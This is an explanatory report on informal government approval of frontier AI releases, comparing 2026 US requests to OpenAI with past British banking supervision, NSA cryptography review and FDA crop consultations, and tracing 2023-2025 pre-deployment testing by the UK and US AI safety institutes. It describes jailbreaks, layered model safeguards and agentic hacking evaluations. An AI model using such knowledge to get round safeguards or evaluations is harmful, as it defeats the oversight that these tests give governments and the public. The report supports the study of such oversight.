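# Informal government approval of frontier AI models before release

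## What an informal approval is and what gives it force

Informal approval is a government's agreement to the launch of an AI model, sought or given though no law requires it. On July 7, 2026, the news site Axios reported in *Scoop* that the Trump administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to launch its model GPT-5.6 to the public. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, wrote the next day that the Commerce Department had cleared the model, ending a preview for about 20 vetted partners. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of a launch. The official pointed to the June order, a presidential directive of June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary review of models before launch.

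Both accounts can be true. No US statute required OpenAI to ask, so officials had no legal permission to grant. But OpenAI had stated in its June 26 announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that it was starting with a small group of users because the government had asked it to. A company that narrows a launch at officials' request, and widens it once they have finished testing, has in practice waited for their agreement. It is uncertain how explicit that agreement was, because the report of a "green light" comes from one unnamed source and the White House denies it.

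As a rough test, officials' agreement to a launch mattered if the developer (a company that trains AI models) would have launched on a different day or to different customers had the officials said nothing. This holds whatever either side calls the agreement. Informal approval therefore differs from pre-release review, which is government testing of a model before launch, whether or not the result affects the launch. A developer can submit a model for review and still launch on the date it had planned, and officials can ask for a delay without testing the model.

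### Frontier models and the moment of release

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Even a leading model soon leaves this category as more capable ones are released.

OpenAI and its main American rivals, Anthropic and Google, run their frontier models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Each developer can therefore watch how people use its model, change the model, or switch it off. It can also add safeguards against harmful use. OpenAI described the safeguards on GPT-5.6 as layers. It trained the model to refuse prohibited requests, such as help with a cyberattack. Separate programs check each answer as the model produces it, and can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation. Suspicious requests can also lead to a review of the customer's whole account.

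A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks work for only one narrow request, while others work across many. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for the broader kind before the preview. No developer can show that it has found them all, so an official who asks whether a model is safe to launch is partly asking how much searching is enough.

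A developer gives up most of this control when it releases an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's behaviour. Once they are published, anyone can download the model, run it privately and try to strip out the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

Release is therefore the natural point for a government to target. Before it, only one company has the model, and officials know whom to contact. Afterwards, a very large number of people can use the model or attack its safeguards, and a release of open weights can't be undone. Release is also when a developer is most exposed commercially. Willison (2026) quoted an argument by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that a frontier model earns its money in the few months after launch, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay shortens that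 period and costs the developer revenue, but a developer may still agree to wait if it expects to lose more in a longer fight after refusing. OpenAI gave a reason of this sort when it called its limited preview the strongest path to wider availability.

A government that controls only when a model is released has no control over the dangers of unreleased models, which developers use themselves and thieves could steal. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an article in 2025 titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) cites that article in examining how developers use their unreleased models.

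### Four arrangements, from notice to licence

In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) complained that nobody had settled who decides whether to approve a model, on what evidence and with what recourse. The answers depend heavily on which of four arrangements is in use. The arrangements appear here from weakest to strongest.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the launch | If the developer refuses | Review by a court |
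|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to the government | The developer | A penalty if a statute requires notice, otherwise nothing | Of the penalty only |
| Testing without a say over launch | The developer | The government goes without the test | Officials decide nothing that a court could review |
| A request to wait or limit users | The developer in law, both sides in practice | No stated penalty, but officials may turn to other powers | Possible, but rare |
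| A licence | The government | A launch without one breaks the law | Normally available |

California has a form of notice. Its law SB 53 contains the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models but, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, gives the state no authority over deployment. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a register of frontier models as something a government needs before it can make or apply substantive rules. Officials who receive notice gain knowledge and perhaps time to protect their own systems, but they cannot change the release date.

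Testing gives officials more information about a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, examines models under agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for publishing the results, and some frontier developers had not signed one. The Congressional Research Service also noted that a voluntary review leaves gaps when a major developer declines to take part. Still, a developer that learns of a serious flaw through testing may choose to delay the launch.

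In a request, officials state the outcome they want. In June, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), both part of the White House, approached OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Requests don't always concern customers. In September, officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British government testers until US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

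Some critics see no real difference between such requests and a licence. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that Ball described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and that others complained it had no published criteria and no appeal. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to pass. If this is right, a request can be harder on a developer than a licence, because a licence applicant has a standard to meet and can contest a refusal. But officials can drop a request in an afternoon, much faster than a statutory procedure can be undone.

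A developer would find it difficult to contest a request in court. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies act, lets courts review an agency's final action, and a telephone call that binds nobody hardly counts as one. The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't help either, because it excludes any right that a party could enforce against the government. The main remaining basis for a challenge is the First Amendment, which forbids officials to coerce private parties into suppressing speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed the gun-rights group to pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop it. In *Ruling by bullying*, Álvarez Ugarte (2026) observes that such cases reach a court only when an injured third party sues or the target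 resists, and that both are unusual. A developer with another model due in a few months has an obvious reason not to resist, since it will want to stay on good terms with the people who will look at that model.

A licence is a permission that the law requires before a company may act. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a licensing scheme in which a developer could release a frontier model, as a service or a download, only when the government could assure the public of its safety. The paper warns of litigation if officials adopt such a scheme before settling the constitutional questions. The June order disclaims any authority for a licence, but the disclaimer covers only the section on model review. The order also does not change the powers that agencies already hold under other statutes.

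### Why developers comply with requests

Legal scholars call this kind of official pressure "jawboning". In *Against Jawboning*, Bambauer uses the term for enforcement by threats and other informal means at the edge of an agency's authority or outside it. He grades the pressure by how strongly it compels and how specifically the law authorises it. Álvarez Ugarte defines a threat of regulation more broadly and neutrally, as any statement or act by which officials with regulatory power over someone convey that they want different conduct. The officials need not mention a penalty, because the listener knows what powers they have. He gives the example of a chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, who pressed broadcasters to keep evening television suitable for children. The broadcasters complied swiftly, and the chairman later testified that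 he had merely offered some thoughts.

For an AI developer, at least five considerations can stand behind a polite request:

- Congress may legislate if companies do not cooperate, and the Congressional Research Service points to a bill that would make testing before deployment compulsory.
- Officials may hold powers under other laws, such as the Commerce Department's power to inform a company privately that it needs an export licence, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies as the likely basis for an order against Anthropic in June.
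- The government is a customer, and it can take its contracts elsewhere or label a company a supply chain risk, as the Department of War did to Anthropic in February 2026.
- Intelligence agencies have classified knowledge that a developer may want, and the June order provides for sharing secret assessments of a model's hacking ability with its developer.
- After an accident, a developer that took part in the government's review can say it did what careful companies do, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that voluntary schemes tend to harden into just such a standard of care.

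The last two are inducements that a developer might welcome, which is one reason to be careful with the word "threat". Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company gave way to pressure or was persuaded, and the company may not be sure itself.

An older case shows that a regulator can put pressure on companies with a statement that has no legal force, though the pressure can fail if a company sues. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) describes a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, listed four "Internet Freedoms" that companies should respect, without making a rule. The agency nevertheless investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In 2005 the company settled with a "voluntary" payment of $15,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. When the FCC later acted against Comcast, a much larger company, over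 its handling of internet traffic, Comcast sued, and in 2010 the court held that the agency had lacked jurisdiction.

Brito was replying to Wu (2011), whose *Agency Threats* had defended this way of governing for industries in rapid change. Wu argues that an agency facing a new technology has poor information. If it writes a binding rule, it may lock a mistake into law for years, but if it does nothing, it gives up oversight at what may be the critical time. A warning lets it act now and revise later. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in a settled industry, where the facts are clearer.

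Brito considers this a false choice. An agency that lacks facts can open a public inquiry, hold workshops, or begin a rulemaking and later abandon it, and US law also allows emergency rules. He thinks officials who prefer threats do so to avoid procedure, and that the companies they threaten lose the protection procedure gives them.

Frontier AI in 2026 fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could. Brito's alternatives also require an agency with the power to write the rule in question, and it is far from clear that any US agency had general power over the release of AI models. But much of Brito's objection still holds, because officials can publish what they asked for and why even when a technology is changing fast and they must withhold the technical details.

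Wu's defence depends on how settled an industry is, but for requests the number of companies may matter more. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) observed that the June order relies on the cooperation of leading AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An official can telephone three companies in a morning, and each can find out whether the other two are also waiting. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) supports voluntary review but concedes that a developer that takes part ships later than one that stays out. If only three companies can build frontier models and all of them wait, none loses ground to the others, but requests might fail with fifteen companies.

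## Informal approval before AI: London banks, cryptography papers and modified crops

Three older practices give some evidence on whether government requests fail once more people can refuse them. For decades after the Second World War, the Bank of England supervised London's leading banks mainly by talking to their managers. In the early 1980s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked researchers to show it their cryptography papers before publication. Since the 1990s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited developers of genetically modified crops to consult it before selling them. The bankers, researchers and seed companies had no legal duty to take part.

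### The Bank of England and the lenders outside its circle

The Bank of England watched a small group of firms most closely. It included the discount houses, which dealt in short-term government and commercial debt, and the accepting houses, merchant banks that guaranteed the bills used to finance trade. In 1945 eleven discount houses effectively made up their market, according to the Bank's *The London discount market*, and there were twelve in the 1960s. The clearing banks, which took most of the country's deposits, were also few. Arch (2015), in *Competition and the London Clearing Banks, 1946-1979*, counts eleven just after the war.

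About fifteen people in the Bank of England's Discount Office handled supervision. The Bank's *Supervision of banks and other deposit-taking institutions* describes how they studied the balance sheet of each discount and accepting house every year, then discussed its results and plans with its senior managers. They also met the clearing banks regularly, but not to discuss their balance sheets. A newer company had to gain "recognitions" in stages. For instance, a clearing bank might agree to handle its payments, and later the Bank might agree to buy its bills at the best rate. Once the company had the highest recognition, it counted as a full bank, and everyone understood that the Bank would now monitor it.

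The discount and accepting houses put up with this because they depended on the Bank of England. A discount house that ran short of cash could borrow from the Bank, and an accepting house earned its living from bills that the Bank was willing to take. *Supervision and central banking*, a 1987 speech by the Bank's deputy governor, describes an exchange in which the houses accepted the Bank's requirements as "the price for their close commercial relationship with us". The clearing banks depended on the Bank less directly, but until 1971 officials tolerated their interest-rate cartel, which kept their margins comfortable.

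An Act of 1946 also allowed the Bank of England to make recommendations to bankers and, with the Treasury's authority, to turn them into binding directions. In its April 1978 account of the later crisis, the Bank said it had never issued a direction. The Treasury had not even taken the preliminary step of declaring who counted as a banker under the Act.

This system did not cover every firm that took deposits. In *Competition, innovation and regulation in British banking* (1983), Fforde, an adviser to the Bank's governor, observes that a newcomer could hardly join the clearing banks but could easily compete with them, because nobody needed a licence to take deposits. Finance houses, which lent to people buying goods on instalments, were early competitors. Arch quotes figures showing that their deposits grew from £38 million in 1951 to £654 million in 1965.

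Official policy then helped the outsiders. In the later 1960s the Bank enforced strict ceilings on how much each bank could lend. Banks that kept to their ceilings had to turn borrowers away, and some of those borrowers went to lenders without ceilings. The Bank tried to persuade these lenders to accept credit limits. The larger finance houses agreed in 1965, but a number of other companies resisted. The Bank doubted that it could or should use the 1946 Act to compel them, and it thought that treating them as banks would mislead the public. The Bank conceded that, by the end of the decade, lending outside the ceilings was appreciably weakening its control of credit.

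Under Section 123 of the Companies Act 1967, an outside lender could also obtain a certificate that it carried on a banking business for the purposes of the moneylending laws. The Board of Trade, a government department, checked what kind of business the company did but did not judge how well it was run. The Board and its successor had granted 175 certificates by March 1978, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament. Depositors could easily mistake the certificate for official approval of the company, although certified companies were not supervised as a result.

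In 1971 the authorities abolished the ceilings, partly because they hoped the outside lenders would shrink once the banks could compete freely, but those lenders grew. They borrowed short-term in the money markets and put much of the money into property, which they could not sell quickly. In November 1973 one of them, London and County Securities, could not renew its deposits, and depositors began to withdraw money from similar companies. The Bank and the English and Scottish clearing banks set up a joint rescue, known as the lifeboat. Its committee first met on December 28, 1973, and the rescue eventually supported 26 companies, eight of which later went into receivership or liquidation.

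The lifeboat was itself an informal request, and even the clearing banks, which were inside the circle, complied only up to a certain cost. They agreed at once to take part, but by August 1974 the support had approached £1,200 million, about 40% of their combined capital and reserves, and they refused to share in any more. The Bank carried the additional risk alone, and lifeboat support peaked at £1,285.4 million in March 1975.

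A property boom, loose credit and then sharply rising interest rates all contributed to the crisis, and the Bank had not been supervising most of the companies that failed, so the crisis can't be blamed simply on informal supervision. What the Bank did next counts against the view that the method works only with a few firms. In the summer of 1974, still without a statute, it extended its supervision to about 100 banks and 60 other deposit-taking companies, which had to send in quarterly figures and attend interviews. Some that would have resisted a year or two earlier "positively welcomed" the intrusion, as the Bank of England put it, because they hoped that depositors would trust a company the Bank was watching. By November 1978 the Bank was informally supervising about 200 British institutions, according to a Treasury minister quoted in Hansard (1978).

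The deputy governor doubted in 1987 that this cooperation would have outlasted the fear. He doubted even more that the largest banks, which the Bank had at first exempted from the new reporting, would have accepted supervision voluntarily. He thought the government's promise to legislate had given the Bank the backing it needed during the nearly four years before Parliament acted.

The Banking Act received royal assent on April 4, 1979, as Hansard's *Secondary banking safeguards* records. It prohibited companies, apart from some exempt bodies such as building societies, from taking deposits without the Bank's authorisation. Ministers expected about 500 institutions to need authorisation. Under the bill, a company could appeal against the Bank's decision to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who had to refer the case to an independent tribunal, and could then appeal to the courts. The crisis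 was only one cause of the Act. A European directive of December 1977 also required Britain to license its deposit-takers, so the end of the informal system does not prove that it had become unworkable.

### Cryptography papers and the National Security Agency

The NSA's review of papers grew out of a dispute in 1977, when an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that speakers at a coming symposium might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. The institute held the symposium anyway, and the government took no action (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). The NSA's director denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

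Other officials did use the law. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, learned that the Patent Office had imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented. He risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. The government lifted both orders that year after public protests.

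The argument then moved to research funding. In 1980 the NSA told the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, that publishing results from two proposed projects could seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both, but it required one of the researchers, Leonard Adleman, to report any result that might need classification and withhold it for up to sixty days while officials decided.

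The same year, a body representing American universities set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of papers but rejected it. They had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, and they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

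Under a scheme proposed in 1981, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as secrecy allowed, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice. This procedure was more orderly than the requests to AI developers in 2026, which critics said offered no appeal.

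By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised national security concerns about two of them, and Wallerstein writes that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. He doesn't say how many authors declined to submit their papers. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 is a substantial share of its output, but may not be all of it.

The best-documented refusal came from Davida, a member of the study group, who voted against the scheme and wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could draw a clear line between basic research and knowledge useful for building a real system, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would become a step towards a compulsory one. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau similarly objected that mathematicians had until then worked free of government restraint.

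Other authors probably participated in part because it was so little trouble. The NSA read a paper while the journal's referees were reading it, so an author lost no time, and the agency seldom objected. Some institutions already shared their work with the NSA. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, routinely sent the agency its cryptography results when it sent them to outside experts for comment. The secrecy orders were also recent, and the NSA had begun to offer research grants of its own.

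The NSA was less content, because it reviewed papers at the same time as journals did and a damaging one might reach too many readers before the agency could object. It most feared that the review would miss a "blockbuster", a single paper reporting a radical breakthrough. The agency expected this danger to grow as more researchers entered the field, drawn partly by business interest in encryption. In 1982, however, the field still had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and its growth had not yet caused the scheme to fail.

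### Modified crops and the Food and Drug Administration

The crop consultations have lasted much longer. They rest on a 1992 FDA policy statement, which the agency's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still lists among its guidance. A developer discusses a new plant with the FDA and explains why food from it is safe and lawful. The FDA may ask, for example, whether the plant contains a new allergen or a substance that counts as an unapproved food additive. According to FindLaw's *Guide On Consultation Procedures*, the FDA considers a consultation complete once it and the developer have resolved every such issue. It then adds the crop to a public list.

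FDA's request is mild. Its *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* says the agency "anticipates" that developers who decide to sell a new modified variety will take part. Companies have generally done so. The food-law blog Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019) reported 184 consultations between 1995 and April 2019. By February 2026 the total was about 200, according to ASTA (2026), the American seed industry's trade association. ASTA believes that nearly all transgenic plants (those carrying genes from another organism) sold for food had gone through the process. It has an interest in the claim, but is well placed to know what its members did.

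The FDA proposed in 2001 to make notice mandatory, but the process was still voluntary in 2026. Almost everyone was already taking part, so a mandate would have added few participants, though it would also have placed little extra burden on existing ones.

Developers have good commercial reasons to consult. A company that sells food must in any case ensure that it is safe and lawful, and a consultation reveals problems before the crop is grown and sold. A completed consultation also gives the developer a public record to show grain buyers and food manufacturers, which are unlikely to want a modified crop that the FDA has never discussed. The biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO (2017), told the FDA that the process had worked well and that its members did not find the information requests unduly burdensome, although it asked for faster reviews.

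Gene editing lets a developer alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. As it gets cheaper, smaller companies and university laboratories should find it easier to enter the business. At least one company, Calyxt, has consulted the FDA about an edited crop, a soybean high in oleic acid. The FDA now offers two voluntary routes for edited plants, a full consultation or a simpler meeting, depending on risk. In a meeting, unlike a consultation, the agency does not evaluate the developer's safety assessment, according to FDA's *Premarket Meetings Regarding Food from Genome Edited Plants*. Daily Intake's *FDA Updates Guidance on Premarket Engagement for Genome Edited Plant Varieties* (2024) reports that the agency began publishing a list of these meetings on December 16, 2024.

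That list names only the developers who came forward, so readers cannot tell from it how many sold an edited crop without a meeting. ASTA's "nearly all" covers only transgenic plants. It is therefore still unclear whether a larger and more varied set of developers will keep consulting.

### Separating numbers from the other causes

London counts as three observations here, because the Bank dealt with different groups of lenders at different times.

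| Whom officials asked | How many | Reasons to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bank's inner circle, to 1973 | About a dozen discount houses, the accepting houses, and eleven clearing banks or fewer | Access to the Bank's money, a tolerated cartel | Compliance |
| Lenders outside the circle, in the 1960s | No reliable count | Few | Larger finance houses accepted credit limits, others resisted |
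| Banks and other deposit-takers, 1974 to 1979 | About 160, later 200 | Fear of withdrawals, then a promised law | Compliance |
| Cryptography researchers, 1981 to 1982 | A few dozen | Low cost, ties to colleagues, recent secrecy orders | About 46 papers submitted, concerns about two |
| Developers of transgenic crops, since 1995 | About 200 consultations | Duty to sell safe food, a public record for buyers | Nearly all took part |

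The Bank had less trouble getting lenders to go along with its requests in 1974, when it approached about 160 companies at once, than in the 1960s. The lenders' dependence on the regulator explains this far better than their number does. They were no fewer and no more alike than before, but they had become frightened, and the Bank could offer them something they badly wanted.

Supervising more firms this way took more staff. By 1978 the Bank needed about seventy people for work that fifteen had done before the crisis, and it relied more on regular statistical returns. It also had the backing of a promised statute. The Bank's experience from 1974 to 1979 therefore shows that a regulator can supervise 200 firms without a law for a while, if it has the staff and the firms expect a law soon. It provides little evidence about whether a regulator could do so indefinitely.

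In the 1960s, each limit on the banks created customers for lenders outside the system, so restraint by some firms rewarded others for staying out. The number of companies inside the system is a poor guide to this danger. Mergers cut the clearing banks from eleven to six by 1979, yet the Bank's control over credit weakened during the same period. The more useful number was how many companies could make the loan, whether or not the Bank had ever spoken to them. The argument about frontier developers should also count every company able to build such a model.

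The harm done by a single refusal also matters. A lender that ignored a credit ceiling weakened the policy by roughly the amount it lent, so the Bank could tolerate a few refusals. The NSA wanted to keep particular ideas secret, and one published paper could reveal them no matter how many other authors had cooperated. New entrants were therefore a greater threat to the NSA than to the Bank, since any new researcher might publish without asking. In this respect, releasing an open-weight model is more like publishing a paper than making a loan.

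The effect of shared background is harder to isolate. In London it coincided with dependence, because the Bank consulted established bankers before it recognised a new one. The cryptographers are a better test, because they mostly knew one another but had much weaker ties to the NSA. They still disagreed openly about whether to cooperate at all. Familiarity can also make a regulator too relaxed. The 1979 Act put recognised banks under lighter supervision than other deposit-takers, and in 1984 the Bank had to rescue one of them, Johnson Matthey Bankers, when it failed. The deputy governor later called the distinction an obstacle to effective supervision of the recognised banks, and the Banking Act of 1987 removed it.

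The crop consultations neither support nor refute the claim that informal approval fails when many companies are involved. There were only about 200 in three decades, or six or seven a year, and large companies may account for many of them. It is easier to explain why companies took part by looking at what the FDA asked of them. A seed company that skipped the consultation would have saved some effort but lost a record that helped it sell the crop, whereas a lender that ignored the credit ceiling gained its rivals' customers. An AI developer that submits a model for testing may be in much the same position as the seed company, particularly if its customers value the result. A developer that agrees to delay a launch is closer to a bank that obeyed the ceiling and turned borrowers away.

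## 2023 to 2025: companies promise governments early access

From 2023 to 2025, governments mainly asked AI developers to let them test new models, which was asking for less than a delayed launch. On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to President Biden. According to the White House's press summary, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to internal and external security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts.

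The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was narrower. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and public reports on the safety tests of significant new models. But the promises covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, so a company that trailed the leaders could release its best model yet without having promised to test it. The companies also did not promise to include a government among the outside testers. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

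Eight more companies joined in September. Tech Newsday's *AI companies pledge to make AI systems more trustworthy* (2023) lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than the company's own current best, so trailing its competitors no longer exempted a company. Both groups intended their promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

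### Britain asks to do the testing itself

Britain secured a promise of early access before the White House did. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let his government test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He announced in June that they would give "early or priority access", but his officials had not worked out what that meant. They first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand them too. Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

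Another problem was that the tests would run on the companies' own computers, where employees might watch and then adjust a model so that it passed. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of their questions. For instance, they might ask about a harmless virus, on the theory that a model able to plan difficult experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one.

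The pledge became international on November 2, 2023, the second day of an AI safety summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, lists ten countries and the European Union as participants, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but is not on this list. The participants recognised that working together on testing was important, and governments accepted a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated frontier models. The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The statement sets no deadline, specifies no form of access and does not commit any company to handing over a particular model.

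Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, described something firmer, a "landmark agreement" on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". At the summit he launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which took over from a government task force and had £100 million in public money, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

### A reporting duty with a legal basis

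Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, made some disclosure mandatory. It required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government when they trained one and to share their safety test results, according to ITPro's *Biden Administration seeks industry views on AI safety guidelines*. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to collect information from companies.

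The reporting duty required companies to notify the government but gave officials no power to stop a launch. The Congressional Research Service records that President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The testing agreements did not depend on the duty and survived its repeal.

### Models launched without the promised tests

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access to its models before launch, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety summarised the report and the replies in its newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without leaving time for UK AISI to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued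 that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. People at other developers worried about leaks of intellectual property and slower launches.

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) was more positive. The institute's chair wrote that leading companies had shown "real engagement" with testing before launch, but he could point to only one frontier model that his staff had tested in time. This was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later identified as one of the models the institute had tested before release. Two of TIME's sources said the test found no significant new risks.

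Whether the companies broke a promise depends on which version of the promise one accepts. A company that skipped the test fell short of what Sunak had described. It is much harder to find a breach of the chair's statement, because it didn't commit anyone to a particular test. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter debated this in the comments, and one pointed out that the companies had not denied making a commitment when reporters asked. The most likely explanation is a verbal understanding whose details nobody had settled.

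Only a handful of companies could build a frontier model at the time, and most of them still launched without the test. Having few developers is therefore not enough to make them comply with requests. Britain also had little leverage over these companies. TIME reported that British officials put staying on good terms with them first, because antagonising them risked losing access altogether. The Bank of England could ask more of the discount houses because they needed its money.

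Access then improved. Anthropic gave UK AISI the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its launch in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with its US counterpart, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. On August 29, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, now CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced written access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. US AISI would also work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding, so either company could still have refused. But the request now came from their home government, so Meta's objection to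 foreign oversight did not apply.

### How a government tests a model

The two institutes published detailed accounts of two joint tests in late 2024. One covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and the other covered OpenAI's o1, released on December 5. In their technical report on the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

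1. The developer gave both institutes access to a version of the model for a limited period before launch.
2. Staff tried out their tests on a separate set of practice tasks and read through the results, looking for technical faults that made the model seem weaker than it was.
3. They adjusted the instructions and software tools to remove those faults, then ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results, corrected a few remaining bugs and shared their initial findings with the developer before the launch.
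5. They published a report after the launch.

With o1, some faults remained after the first full run, so staff returned to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, with deeper tests taking longer. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a written report. If they reveal a worrying jump in ability, staff spend another week or two drawing out the model's abilities by hand and devising new attacks. The deepest tier can take several weeks and may include trials that measure whether people do a potentially harmful task better with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to prefer the first tier, although UK AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

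Many of the tests ran the model as an agent that works through a task on its own. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model proposed a command, the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the result, and the model then proposed the next step. In the American hacking tests, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or solving a puzzle. A computer could check the answer.

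For their technical report on o1 (2024), US AISI and UK AISI gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, with up to 100 messages per attempt. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, because a real user who can easily check the result can keep trying. By this measure, o1 solved 45% of the tasks, compared with 35% if it had only one attempt at each.

The table gives the main scores from that report and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Each "best rival" is the highest-scoring older model that the institutes ran for comparison.

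| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hacking tasks (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The technical report gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46%, while NIST's summary gives 36%. The table uses the technical report's figure.

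Small differences in these scores mean little. Of the 40 hacking tasks, Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and its best rival solved 14 (35%). The result for o1 is more convincing, because it solved every task that any of the comparison models solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them solved.

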